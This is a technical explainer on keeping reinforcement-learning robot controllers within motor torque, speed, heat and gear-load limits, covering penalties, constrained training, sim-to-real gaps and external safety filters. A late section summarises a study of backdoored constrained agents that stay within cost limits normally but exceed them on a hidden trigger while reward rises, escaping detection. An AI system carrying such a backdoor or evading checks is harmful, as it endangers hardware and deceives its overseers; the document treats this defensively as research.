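All of these models are simplifications. NVIDIA's *Articulation Joint Drive Performance Envelope* documents a similar model that omits temperature and rapid changes, among other factors. According to *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling* (2026), the real region shrinks further when a robot runs at very high speed for a long time, because less of the supply voltage is available to produce torque. Simple motor models omit this effect, which matters little at low and moderate speeds.

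A rectangular limit on torque and speed can still be reasonable if its corner is in the right place. *Booster Lab* (2026) measured the motors of a humanoid robot and put the corner at the bend in each measured curve. For the knee, this gave 60 newton-metres and 12.57 radians per second, or two turns a second. This rectangle should fit inside the motor's real limits, but it prevents the simulated robot from using any speed beyond the bend.

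### Robots trained with and without the operating region

In 2023, a 45-kilogram four-legged robot called KAIST Hound ran at 6.5 metres per second on a treadmill, just above the previous record of 6.4 for a legged robot with electric motors. In *Actuator-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Shin, Song and colleagues (2023) trained it in a simulator that clipped every torque to the motor operating region. They also capped the torque to keep the windings from burning out.

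A second policy, trained for comparison with only fixed limits, matched the first policy's 6.5 metres per second in simulation. On the real robot, it reached only 4.5 and fell at 5. Below about 3 metres per second, the missing limit made no difference because the policy never commanded more than the motors could deliver. A developer who tested the robot only at walking speed would not have noticed the error.

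With clipping, the policy also learned to command torques beyond the motor's limit less often. The excess torque no longer made the simulated robot faster, but the sudden changes in target angle that produced it still incurred a penalty for jerky movement. The study is now mainly of historical interest, since common simulators have motor limits built in.

*Learning Impact-Rich Rotational Maneuvers via Centroidal Velocity Rewards and Sim-to-Real Techniques* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in a 12-kilogram one-legged hopper trained to do a front flip. A policy trained with fixed motor limits completed the flip in its own simulator. In a simulator with the true motor operating region, the same policy took off too weakly and landed before completing the rotation. The policy trained with the true operating region completed the flip on the real robot.

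Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested a Unitree G1 humanoid on flips, breakdancing and acrobatics, adding one feature to the training at a time. Adding the operating region made the flips stable, but some acrobatic moves still failed, mainly because hard landings triggered the robot's protection against high current or heavy braking. Those moves became stable only after the researchers also penalised heavy braking at the knees. They rated each type of movement as stable, unstable or failed at each stage but gave no success rates, so the size of each improvement is unclear.

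### Speed, acceleration and position

A speed limit usually works through the torque as well. *Joint Safety Limits Explained*, a guide to the files that describe a robot's joints, sets out a rule of this type, which for forward motion amounts to

$$\tau \le k_v\,(\omega_{\max} - \omega)$$

where $k_v$ sets how sharply the limit takes effect. With $k_v$ at 5 and a maximum speed of 20 radians per second, the controller can push with at most 10 newton-metres at a speed of 18, and not at all at 20. At 21 the bound is −5, so the controller has to brake.

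An acceleration limit restricts how much the speed can change between one command and the next:

$$\omega_{\text{new}} = \max\left(\omega_{\text{old}} - \alpha\,\Delta t,\ \min\left(\omega_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\Delta t,\ \omega_{\text{wanted}}\right)\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the largest permitted acceleration and $\Delta t$ the time between commands. If $\alpha$ is 8 radians per second squared and the policy acts four times a second, the speed can change by at most 2 radians per second at each step. A policy that kept switching between full speed forwards and backwards would produce much gentler movements under this rule. MuJoCo's motor model can also limit how fast the current changes, because real motor drivers often do this to protect the windings and electronics.

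Position limits keep each joint angle $\theta$ between a minimum and a maximum. Preventing self-collision can take an additional rule, as on Olympus, a 14.5-kilogram four-legged robot designed for jumping on Mars. Olsen and Alexis (2026), in *Towards Low-Gravity Planetary Exploration using Reinforcement Learning*, describe legs in which two motors move a shared linkage, so the safe range of one motor depends on the angle of the other:

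$$\theta_{\min} \le \theta \le \theta_{\max}, \qquad \theta_{\text{low}} \le \theta_{\text{inner}} + \theta_{\text{outer}} \le \theta_{\text{high}}$$

Suppose two motors may each turn up to 120 degrees, but their angles may add up to no more than 200 degrees. Then either motor can safely turn to 110 degrees on its own, but both cannot do so at once.

Simulated joints also never wear out, unlike real ones. A policy could slam a joint into its stop thousands of times during training without damaging it, and could learn to use the stop as a brake unless the developers discourage this.

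### A gear that broke on landing

The first policy for the real hopper had no limit on the load on the robot's gears. The robot completed one front flip, but when it landed from the second, the sun gear (the small central gear of the gearbox) in its ankle fractured, which ended the experiment.

Kang and colleagues had already penalised hard contact with the ground, but this did not protect the gear. Two motors drive the ankle through a closed linkage, which can concentrate a moderate impact on one of them. They therefore added an estimate of the load that reaches each motor's gears:

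$$\tau_{\text{inst}} = \sum_{\text{contacts}} \frac{J^{\top}\lambda}{\Delta t_{\text{sim}}}, \qquad \tau_{\text{load}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{steps}} |\tau_{\text{inst}}|$$

The impulse at a point of contact, $\lambda$, is force multiplied by time. The matrix $J^\top$ converts it into an angular impulse at the joint, and dividing by the length of a simulation step, $\Delta t_{\text{sim}}$, gives a torque. The second formula averages the size of this torque over the $n$ simulation steps between two commands from the policy.

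For example, an impulse of 1 newton-second that acts 5 centimetres from the joint during a one-millisecond step produces a torque of 50 newton-metres. If the other nine steps before the next command have no contact, $\tau_{\text{load}}$, the average over all ten steps, is only 5 newton-metres. The average can therefore hide a brief peak, although simulated peaks this short are not very reliable.

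The researchers added a penalty for high loads, but an impact is so brief that later rewards might outweigh the penalty. They therefore gave the episode a 50% chance of ending whenever the load exceeded a critical value, so an agent that overloads the gear loses, on average, half of the reward it could still have earned. Ending the episode every time would have better matched the effect of a broken gear on a real robot, but the agent needs to survive some bad landings early in training to learn how to make better ones.

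The new policy learned to touch down on one corner of the foot and roll onto the rest, which spread the impact over a longer time. The estimated peak load on the real gear fell from about 21 newton-metres to 17, and the robot completed eight trials without a mechanical failure.

This is good evidence that the landing became gentler, but weak evidence about how long the gear will last. Kang and colleagues could not measure the load directly, so they calculated it from the motor's torque and acceleration. They also ran few trials. A policy that broke a gear on one landing in five would still complete eight landings without breaking one about 17% of the time.

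### Limits that are too low or too high

A tight limit protects the hardware but can stop the agent from learning the task at all. Kataoka, Chung and colleagues (2023), in *Bi-Manual Block Assembly via Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning*, measured both effects on two robot arms that had to join three magnetic blocks into a U shape. They clipped the commanded joint speeds to keep accelerations within the arms' limits, and penalised the agent whenever a contact force exceeded a threshold. A simple penalty of this type is

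$$r_{\text{force}} = -w\,\max(0,\ F - F_{\max})$$

where $F$ is the contact force and $w$ sets the size of the penalty. One threshold applied to all contacts. Another, lower one applied to contact between a block and the floor, because an arm that presses a block into the floor can easily overload its own joints. The table shows how the floor threshold affected training in simulation. The forces are in the simulator's own units.

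| Floor-force threshold | Training steps to reach 90% success |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | Below 10% success after 3 billion steps |
| 1.5 | 1.42 billion |
| 2.5 | 1.22 billion |
| 3.75 | 1.03 billion |
| 5.0 | 0.84 billion |

The researchers chose a threshold of 2.5 because policies trained at 3.0 or higher often caused electrical faults in the real arms, although the highest threshold looks best in simulation alone. The usable range was narrow, since the agent failed to learn at 1.0. Learning was just as sensitive to the threshold for all contacts. The agent learned quickly at 5.0, took three times as long at 4.0 and failed to learn at 3.0.

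Kataoka and colleagues trained at most two policies per setting and kept the better one, so the exact boundaries are uncertain. The final policy succeeded in at least 95% of simulated trials but only 10 of 20 real ones, so sensible force limits did not fully close the gap between simulation and reality.

Torque limits involve the same trade-off. *Learning to Locomote* (Reda, Tao and van de Panne, 2020) describes earlier experiments that scaled the torque limits of simulated walkers by factors from 0.6 to 1.6. Higher limits led to higher scores, and below a certain level the agents could not learn to walk. But high limits also tend to produce unnatural movements. Reda and colleagues suggest starting with high limits, so that the agent can discover how to walk, then lowering them during training, though they did not test this themselves.

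Olsen and Alexis instead gave each task its own limit. Olympus may use up to 10 newton-metres per motor for walking and 12 for turning its body in mid-air. Jumping can use the motors' full torque, which is 18 or 24.8 newton-metres depending on the motor. For a leg motor rated at 24.8 newton-metres, the walking limit reduces the maximum heating to about a sixth of that at full torque.

Turning in mid-air needs further restrictions because the legs meet almost no resistance and can move extremely fast. Above a set speed, the simulator therefore allows only torque that slows the joint:

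$$\tau\,\omega \le 0 \quad \text{whenever} \quad |\omega| > \omega_{\text{safe}}$$

The researchers tested only the mid-air policy on the real robot, which they mounted on a rotating rod. They kept the torque limit of 12 newton-metres and also smoothed the leg movements because the mounting was unstable. A 90-degree roll took 2.6 seconds, compared with 0.96 seconds in simulation without the smoothing. The walking and jumping policies ran only in simulated Martian gravity, so nobody has shown that their limits suit the real robot.

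### Heat builds up too slowly for training

A training episode often lasts only a few seconds, while a motor can take tens of minutes to overheat. Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026), in *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, measured this slow heating on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot that shuts down when any of its twelve motors reaches about 86 °C. An extra 10 watts of heating raises a motor's temperature by about half a degree in 20 seconds, but by roughly 20 degrees in the long run.

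The measured heat output of a hip or thigh motor is about 12 watts at 5 newton-metres of torque and 49 watts at 10. Doubling the torque would therefore warm the motor by only about 2 extra degrees during a 20-second test, but if the robot kept going, the difference would eventually exceed 70 degrees and force a shutdown. An agent that learned from temperature readings in short episodes would see almost no difference between the two torques.

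Ségas and colleagues instead had the simulator predict the temperature at which each motor would eventually settle. For a single motor, ignoring other sources of heat, the prediction is

$$T_{\infty} = T_a + R_T\,k\,\overline{\tau^2}$$

where $k$ converts squared torque into heat and $\overline{\tau^2}$ is the average squared torque over about a second of walking. The full model also includes friction, airflow and the heat that passes between neighbouring motors. The agent received a penalty that depended mainly on the hottest predicted motor, so it could respond to overheating long before any motor was actually hot.

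With a 5-kilogram load, the robot shut down after 19 minutes when it used a policy trained without this penalty. With the new policy, it walked for 174 minutes, until the battery ran out, and its hottest motor stayed 14 degrees below the shutdown temperature. It walked on straighter legs, which takes less torque at the knees. Each policy had only one run with this load, but the difference is very large, and the room was 4 degrees warmer for the new policy's run.

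Protection against heat can also make a robot too cautious. The robot in *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (2026) kept a conservative posture even when its motors were cool, which made steep slopes and stairs harder. *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance* (2026) attributes such caution to heavy temperature penalties and proposes a second policy that adjusts the first according to the motors' temperature. The policy of Ségas and colleagues still climbed stairs well in simulation, but with a stronger penalty it followed speed commands less accurately on several types of terrain and ran only 2 to 4 degrees cooler.

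### Limits that exist only in the simulator

None of these studies involved an attacker. The researchers chose the limits themselves, measured their own hardware and wanted the simulator to be accurate. Their results show that better limits reduce ordinary modelling errors, which is a different problem from poisoning.

Clipping torque in a simulator limits the simulated motor's output but doesn't constrain the policy's actions. A policy trained with a limit of 10 newton-metres can still choose a target angle for which the PD controller commands 40. The simulated motor would deliver 10, but the real motor would deliver as much of the 40 as it could unless the robot's software applied the same limit.

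No policy can make a real motor exceed its operating region, so an error in the simulated region will usually just make a movement fail, though the robot may well fall as a result. A hard landing, however, can load a gear beyond its strength. If a simulator overstated that strength by a factor of two, through error or tampering, the agent could learn landings that broke the real gear, even though every test in that simulator showed a safe load. Tests in a malicious simulator like the one in the Daze attack are therefore a poor way to check whether a policy stays within the hardware's limits.

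A simulated motor can lack its intended limits even if no one has tampered with it. Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.actuators.actuator_cfg* contains a setting called `velocity_limit`, which has no effect on one of the framework's two main types of simulated motor. For that type, the developer has to use `velocity_limit_sim` instead. The documentation explains this clearly, but a developer who missed the note could set `velocity_limit` and train a policy without the intended speed limit.

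Developers can check some limits independently of the simulator. They can compare the torques and speeds from a simulated run with the curve on the motor's data sheet, or measure the curve themselves, as the *Booster Lab* developers did. The thermal model of Ségas and colleagues predicted motor temperatures to within about 1 °C on average in runs they had not used to build it, including runs on a second robot. The strength of a gear is harder to check because the test destroys the part.

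On Olympus, the rule that allows only braking at high speed exists only in the simulator, so it affects the real robot only to the extent that the policy has learned to move slowly. The joint-angle limits apply both in the simulator and on the robot, where a safety filter corrects each target angle before it reaches the motor controllers. Those limits would therefore hold even if the policy had learned from a faulty simulator.

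## Training a controller to respect safety constraints

Developers have to discourage excessive torque commands during training, because clipping torque in a simulator does not by itself teach a policy to command less. They can subtract a penalty from the reward, cut off later rewards after a violation, or set the limit as a separate constraint that the learning algorithm enforces.

### Why a fixed penalty can fail

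A penalty is the simplest of these methods. The developer defines a cost $c$, for example 1 on every step that breaks a limit and 0 otherwise, and trains the agent on

$$r' = r - w\,c$$

where the weight $w$ is a number the developer picks. Suppose a walking robot can learn three gaits, and the developer will accept at most two violations per episode. Ignoring discounting, the gaits score as follows.

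| Gait | Reward per episode | Violations per episode | Score with $w=3$ | Score with $w=6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 200 | 10 | 170 | 140 |
| Medium | 155 | 2 | 149 | 143 |
| Slow | 150 | 0 | 150 | 150 |

With a weight of 3, the agent learns the fast gait and breaks the limit ten times an episode, because the extra reward for speed exceeds the penalties. A weight of 6 prevents this. But if someone later doubles the reward for every gait, the fast one scores 400 − 60 = 340 and the slow one 300, so the agent goes back to breaking the limit. Any change to the reward, whether well-intentioned or malicious, can make a previously effective penalty too small.

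The medium gait earns the most reward of the gaits that meet the limit, but no weight $w$ selects it. It beats the slow gait only if $w$ is below 2.5, and the fast one only if $w$ is above about 5.6. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) prove that a similar problem can arise in continuous tasks. In their example, every weight below 1 gives a solution that ignores the limit, and every weight above 1 gives one that is needlessly cautious.

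Ramirez and colleagues write about deep learning in general rather than robots, but their main criticism of penalty weights applies here too. A penalty weight sets a trade-off without specifying an acceptable level of violations, so developers have to find a suitable weight by trial and error. In one of their examples, a network had to do its job with at least half of its parameters set to zero, and finding an acceptable weight took seven full training runs. They also point out that lowering a weight can pass for routine tuning, whereas raising a stated limit is a visible change. This matters for security because a reviewer would have more trouble recognising a sabotaged weight than a sabotaged limit.

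### Penalties on a humanoid robot

Fixed penalties can still work well when developers tune them carefully. *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2025) used them in a method called HumanUP, which trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to stand up from the ground. The agent first learned in simulation with only weak penalties, and found a motion that took less than a second and was too violent for a real robot. The researchers slowed this motion eightfold and trained a second policy to follow it, raising the penalty weight for exceeding the torque limits from 0.1 to 5. An agent trained with all the penalties from the start never learned to stand.

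To compare policies, they calculated a torque safety score:

$$S = 1 - \tfrac12\left(\text{average of } \frac{|\tau|}{\tau_{\max}} \;+\; \text{share of readings with } \frac{|\tau|}{\tau_{\max}} > 0.8\right)$$

When the simulated robot started on its back, HumanUP stood up in 95.3% of trials and scored 0.93 on torque. An earlier method, designed for animated characters, stood up almost as often (92.6%) but scored only 0.72. A score of 0.93 means that at most about 8% of the torque readings were above 80% of the limit, whereas at 0.72 the share could be as high as 31%. The joint-angle scores were closer, at 0.78 for HumanUP and 0.73 for the earlier method.

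The real robot got up in 78.3% of trials on six kinds of ground, including snow and a grassy slope. The manufacturer's own controller succeeded in 41.7%, took nearly twice as long and heated the arm motors more. The torque scores come only from simulation, and a good score did not guarantee a usable policy. He and colleagues trained one version with a simplified model of the robot's body. It scored 0.92 and stood up in 94% of simulated trials, but failed all five attempts on a real, flat floor.

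Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeFall*, trained the same type of robot to fall with less damage. A small network monitors the sensors and, when a fall has become unavoidable, hands control to a separate falling policy. In simulation it did this about 0.4 seconds before impact. The falling policy's reward includes penalties for contact forces, for forces passing through the joints, and for torques above each motor's rating:

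$$\sum_{\text{joints}} \max\left(0,\ \frac{\tau}{\tau_{\text{rated}}} - 1\right)$$

Contact on the head or hands counts a thousand times as much as contact on the shins or shoulders, because the head and hands are fragile and expensive. The table gives averages from more than 5,000 simulated falls. In damping mode, the motors only resist movement.

| Response to the fall | Peak joint torque (N m) | Peak torque relative to rating | Peak contact force (N) | Contact with protected parts |
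|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep trying to walk | 613 | 12.45 | 4,036 | 99% |
| Damping mode | 304 | 5.73 | 3,138 | 56% |
| SafeFall | 132 | 2.47 | 1,279 | 0.7% |

The paper's headline result is that SafeFall cuts peak torque by 78% and contact force by 68% compared with a robot that keeps trying to walk. Compared with damping mode, a more realistic alternative, it cuts them by 57% and 59%.

On the real robot, the researchers used motion-capture cameras to estimate the peak impulse of a fall, which was 286 newton-seconds with SafeFall and 367 in damping mode. This 22% reduction is much smaller than the headline figures, but it is consistent with the 18% reduction in simulation for the same comparison, although the two measurements cover different lengths of time. The impulse acts on the whole body, so it doesn't show how much load reached any particular gear.

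SafeFall's penalty made overloads smaller, but the average peak torque was still about two and a half times the motor's rating. Meng and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because such motors can often briefly withstand three to five times their rated torque.

### Turning violations into lost rewards

Ending an episode after a violation costs the agent all the reward it could still have earned. Kang and colleagues did this half the time when their hopper overloaded its gears. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, short for "Constraints as Terminations", made the method more gradual, so that a small violation costs less than a large one. At each step, they compute a termination probability

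$$\delta = \max_i\ p_i\,\min\left(1,\ \frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{\max}}\right)$$

where $c_i^+$ is how far the robot has exceeded limit $i$, $c_i^{\max}$ is a running average of the largest recent violations, and $p_i$ is the highest probability allowed for that limit. The algorithm then multiplies the rewards from that step onwards by $1-\delta$. The simulated robot keeps moving, so the agent can still learn how to recover.

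For example, suppose the torque limit is 3 newton-metres, a joint reaches 3.6, and the largest recent violations were about 1.2 above the limit. With $p_i$ at 0.25, $\delta$ is 0.25 × 0.6/1.2 = 0.125, so the agent loses an eighth of its reward from then on. After ten such steps, it would keep about a quarter of that reward.

The advantage over a fixed penalty is that doubling every reward also doubles what the agent loses by a violation, so the ranking of the gaits stays the same. The method needs rewards that are never negative, because otherwise an agent that expected to lose points could benefit from a violation that limited its losses.

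Chane-Sane and colleagues tested the method on Solo-12, a light four-legged robot whose motor torque should not exceed 3 newton-metres. They set more than 60 limits, including limits on torque, speed, acceleration, foot impact and posture. Knee collisions, body collisions and hard foot impacts had a $p_i$ of 1 throughout training. For the other limits, $p_i$ rose from 0.05 to 0.25 during training so that the agent could explore at first.

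In simulation on flat ground, at least one joint exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. With a competing method for constrained learning, the figure was 8%, and the robot followed speed commands less well. The comparison is not entirely even, because the researchers built their own version of the competing method and had to turn some of its constraints into rewards before it would learn. Ending the episode after every violation resulted in a score of zero, probably because an untrained robot is always breaking some limit, so the agent never receives a reward to learn from.

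The real Solo-12 then made 40 attempts at each of three obstacles: stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as its body. Motion-capture cameras tracked its position so that it could be given a map of the terrain. It succeeded in 79.4% of attempts and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. In a second version, the researchers turned the speed command into a constraint. The success rate rose to 90.6%, but torque violations also rose, to 1.7% overall and 3.4% on the platform.

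Enforcing the posture rules everywhere, instead of only on flat ground as usual, did not make the robot safer. The robot succeeded in only 34.4% of attempts and exceeded the torque limit 3.7% of the time, probably because it has to tilt its body to climb the platform.

### Stating the limit directly

In a constrained MDP, the cost stays separate from the reward, and the developer sets a limit $d$ on its expected total. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, write the problem as

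$$\max_\pi\ J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c_t\right] \le d$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the expected return. A common way to solve it is to combine the two parts in a single expression called the Lagrangian:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \left[\,J(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(C(\pi) - d\bigr)\right]$$

This resembles a penalty with weight $\lambda$, known as the multiplier, but the algorithm adjusts the weight during training:

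$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(C(\pi) - d)\bigr)$$

with $\eta$ setting the size of each adjustment. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned price of violation. The price rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls when it has room to spare.

In the gait example, $d$ is 2. Let $\lambda$ start at 0 and $\eta$ be 0.1. The agent begins with the fast gait, whose ten violations raise $\lambda$ by 0.8 at each update. After seven updates, $\lambda$ is 5.6, so the slow gait scores higher. The slow gait has no violations, so $\lambda$ falls by 0.2 at each update until it drops below 5 and the agent returns to the fast gait. From then on, the agent uses the fast gait for one update in every five.

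Averaged over time, the agent breaks the limit exactly twice per episode, as intended, and earns 160, more than the medium gait would. But the finished policy will be fast or slow depending on when training stops. A real policy changes more gradually than this, but *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes oscillation as a widely recognised problem even with a single multiplier. When Ramirez and colleagues used a multiplier on their own small example, they could solve it only by damping the multiplier's changes.

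Engineers have borrowed remedies from control theory. The ordinary update changes the multiplier only by adding up violations over time. One remedy sets the multiplier with a PID controller, which also responds to the current size of the violation and how fast it is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) goes further by estimating the disturbances that push the cost up and compensating for them. This reduced oscillation in simulation, but the researchers leave tests on real robots to future work.

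Even with smoother training, the limit still applies to an average. A policy that used the fast gait in one episode out of five would satisfy the constraint, though it would break the limit ten times in each of those episodes. Limiting the average may be reasonable for heat, which builds up slowly, but it is a poor way to protect a gear that a single overload can break. Some researchers therefore train a network to give each state its own multiplier, so that the limit holds state by state. According to the paper on augmented multipliers, this tends to make the oscillation worse and can penalise safe states near a hazard. The paper's method is meant to correct both problems.

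### When the simulator underestimates the cost

A policy can meet its limit in simulation and still exceed it on the real robot. As and colleagues showed that, under certain assumptions, the real cost is at most the average simulated cost plus a term that grows with the mismatch between simulator and reality. Domain randomisation alone ignores that extra term. Their method, SPiDR, adds an estimate of it to the cost of every step:

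$$\tilde c = c + \kappa \sum_j \text{Var}\bigl(s'_{1,j},\dots,s'_{n,j}\bigr)$$

The program runs the same action in $n$ simulators with slightly different physics, computes the variance of their predictions for each component $j$ of the next state, and adds up these variances. The weight $\kappa$ sets how cautious the agent is. For example, if a policy's expected cost in simulation is 20 and the limit is 25, an uncertainty term of 10 rules that policy out. The agent must then find a policy that has a lower expected cost or avoids situations where the simulators disagree.

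The researchers tested SPiDR on the four-legged Unitree Go1. To keep its legs from hitting each other, they set the cost to 1 whenever any joint entered the outer quarter of its range. They trained each policy entirely in simulation and then ran it ten times on the real robot. Policies trained with SPiDR kept the average cost within the limit. Those trained with ordinary domain randomisation met the limit in simulation but clearly exceeded it on the robot. The researchers got the same result when they repeated the test with PPO.

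The extra caution did not noticeably harm the Go1's walking. The robot completed every trial without falling, and its performance dropped about as much between simulation and reality as it did with ordinary domain randomisation. SPiDR improved performance on a remote-controlled race car, because the more cautious car stopped overshooting its target. Simply setting a stricter limit in simulation did not work on the car. Even with a limit of zero, the car still violated the safety constraint on the real track, because the algorithm never found a policy that met the limit in simulation.

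As and colleagues also prove that a policy trained this way will stay within its limit in the real world, provided that the added term is at least as large as the true effect of the mismatch. Because nobody can calculate that effect in advance, they recommend starting with a large $\kappa$ and lowering it during tests on the real robot. The method also assumes that reality lies close to the range of simulators the engineers chose. It would therefore offer little protection if every simulator contained the same false behaviour, since their predictions would agree.

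### A backdoor in a constrained agent

All of these studies assume that whoever trains the policy wants it to respect the limit. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PNAct*, instead study an attacker who trains an agent for a client, or publishes a ready-made one, and so controls the whole training process. The attacker wants the agent to stay within its cost limit in ordinary use and exceed it when a trigger is present.

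They tested the attack in three simulated tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a standard set of tests for constrained agents. A simple point robot, a car and a four-legged "ant" each have to reach a goal without entering hazardous areas. The limit on total cost was 25 per episode. For each task, they trained backdoored agents in 15 ways, using three constrained learning algorithms, and ran each agent for 100 episodes. The table gives averages over the 15 versions.

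| Task | Cost without trigger | Cost with trigger | Reward without trigger | Reward with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 20.5 | 39.7 | 16.6 | 24.0 |
| Point | 20.5 | 38.1 | 14.5 | 17.9 |
| Ant | 20.0 | 33.1 | 21.6 | 33.0 |

In 40 of the 45 cases, the attack met all the researchers' criteria. The agent stayed within the limit without the trigger and exceeded it with the trigger, and its reward did not fall. The trigger alone does not explain the higher costs, since it changed the average costs of constrained agents without a backdoor by only about 3 at most and lowered the costs of agents trained with no constraint. Even the triggered agents had lower costs than those unconstrained agents, whose costs averaged 48 to 55 with the trigger and 55 to 88 without it.

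A client who monitored only the reward would see the agent doing better when the backdoor was active. Plan2Cleanse searches for low returns by default, but this backdoor raises them. Guo and colleagues say that no existing defence deals with backdoors that raise the cost instead of lowering the reward.

Checking the cost in ordinary episodes would not help much in detecting a backdoor either. Without the trigger, only one of the 45 backdoored agents had an average cost above the limit, compared with four of the nine constrained agents that had no backdoor. A client who chose an agent by measured cost could easily pick a backdoored one. Costs also varied widely between episodes, often by more than the average, so a single high-cost episode would be weak evidence of a backdoor.

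These are simple simulated tasks, and the cost measures entries into marked areas, not torque or joint loads. The study did not test the attack on a physical robot.

### What a learned limit depends on

A constraint in the training objective affects the policy only through the values that the training program computes. PNAct shows what can happen when an attacker runs that program. The cost signal matters just as much, because it is the agent's only information about what counts as a violation. If the program missed half of all violations, through a modelling mistake or tampering, a gait with four real violations per episode would appear to meet a limit of two. The multiplier would then settle too low, and the training records would show a working constraint.

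Developers can reduce this risk by limiting quantities that they can also measure on the real machine. The Go1 measures joint positions accurately, which is partly why As and colleagues chose to limit them. They could therefore check the limit without relying on the simulator, and in doing so they found that ordinary domain randomisation was failing. A limit on gear load, which Kang and colleagues could only estimate, would be harder to verify.

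Constraints are useful against unintentional errors, most of which also show up in ordinary tests because nobody has tried to hide them. If a developer chooses a poor penalty weight, stops training while the multiplier is still oscillating, or relies on an optimistic simulator, the robot will probably exceed its limits in normal use. The developer can then count the violations, compare the count with the stated limit, and train again. A backdoored agent like those in PNAct would pass the same test, so it would also need a limit that does not depend on training.

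## Limits enforced outside the learned controller

Engineers can put a limit between the policy and the motors that applies to every command, whatever the policy has learned. The machine then receives

$$u_{\text{applied}} = F(x,u) \in U(x)$$

where $u$ is the policy's command, $x$ the measured state of the machine, and $U(x)$ the set of commands the engineers permit in that state. The rule $F$ returns a permitted command for every possible $u$. A poisoned policy can output anything, but the motors only ever receive a member of $U(x)$. Nobody has to find the trigger, or even suspect that there is one.

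The limit works only if the sensors report $x$ correctly, the engineers' model of the machine is accurate enough to separate safe commands from unsafe ones, and the software that computes $F$ runs as written. An attacker who can tamper with any of these may be able to defeat the limit, so whoever supplied the policy should have no access to them. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned robot control, describes the arrangement as a policy that proposes actions and an independent mechanism that authorises them.

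### Clipping and rate limits

Clipping is the simplest method and needs the least trust, because a fixed cap requires no model and no measurement of the state. In the earlier PD example, a target angle of 2.5 radians produced a torque command of 78 newton-metres, which a cap of 15 newton-metres would reduce to 15 before it reached the motor.

A torque cap has to come after the PD controller. The safety filter that Olsen and Alexis built for Olympus corrects target angles before they reach the PD controllers, which keeps the legs from colliding but does not cap the torque. With a stiffness of 40 newton-metres per radian, a permitted target of 1 radian still produces 60 newton-metres if the joint is at rest at −0.5 radians.

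A rate limit restricts how much a command can change from one step to the next. If torque can change by at most 5 newton-metres per step, a policy running at 50 hertz needs six steps, or 0.12 seconds, to go from 15 newton-metres in one direction to 15 in the other. This softens the abrupt reversals that wear out gears, but it also slows legitimate corrections. The X-29 simulation showed that a rate limit can make an unstable machine diverge, so a limit that suits a gearbox could make a balancing robot fall over.

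### Limits that several motors share

Clipping each motor's command separately does not work when motors share a limit, such as a fuse that restricts their total current. Suppose two motors may each produce up to 10 newton-metres, but the fuse allows only 12 in total. A command of 10 and 5 satisfies both individual limits and still blows the fuse. The software has to replace it with a pair that satisfies all the limits. The nearest such pair is 8.5 and 3.5, which engineers call the projection of the original command.

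Finding the nearest point can be slow when there are many limits. Tordesillas, Klemm and colleagues (2023), in *RAYEN*, proposed a faster method, which starts from a point $z_0$ known to be well inside the permitted set. The network outputs a step $v$ away from that point, and the program shortens the step if it would leave the set:

$$y = z_0 + \min\bigl(\|v\|,\ \ell(v)\bigr)\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

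Here $\ell(v)$ is the distance from $z_0$ to the edge of the set in the direction of $v$. Starting from zero torque, the command of 10 and 5 becomes 8 and 4. This is slightly further from the original command than the projection is, but it requires only one distance calculation. In a path-planning test, RAYEN was 20 to 7,468 times faster than the other learned methods that always met the limits. RAYEN requires a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two permitted points stays within the set. Limits on torque and current usually form convex sets, but rules against collisions often do not.

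The same tests suggest that a penalty in training is a weak substitute for an enforced limit. In a three-dimensional planning task, Tordesillas and colleagues measured violations as the squared distance from the permitted set. For a network trained with a heavy penalty, the average violation was 0.013 on inputs like those in training and 32 on inputs from a different range. RAYEN had zero violations on both. No attacker was involved, but a trigger is also an input that the developer's tests are unlikely to cover.

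A later version of the paper added tests on ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The researchers imposed four kinds of limit: on each joint's torque, on the total current, on the current in each leg, and on heating. With $c_i$ converting torque to current and $C_i$ weighting each motor's heating, the shared limits have the form

$$\sum_i c_i\,|\tau_i| \le I_{\max}, \qquad \sum_i (C_i\,\tau_i)^2 \le P_{\max}$$

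The policy output target angles 50 times a second. A second loop, running 400 times a second, computed the PD torques, passed them through RAYEN, and converted the results back into target angles for the robot's own motor controllers. Without RAYEN, the robot broke all four kinds of limit in both simulation and reality, but with it, the commands stayed within every limit. These results come from one fixed sequence of walking commands, so they are good evidence that the limits held but show little about how much the limits affected the robot's walking.

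### When the network comes from someone else

Tordesillas and colleagues guarantee that the limits hold for any input and any network weights. Poisoned rewards, simulators and datasets change only the weights, so they cannot break the guarantee.

Someone who supplies the finished network can also leave the constraint out, raise its limits, or add a later step that multiplies its output by ten. A constraint inside an untrusted network therefore protects users only if they can verify that it is there, that its limits are right, and that nothing after it alters the commands.

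Users are safer if they build the constraint themselves from the motor's data sheet and apply it after the last component the supplier controls. On ANYmal D, RAYEN already acts on the torques from the PD controller, so it could run separately from the policy network.

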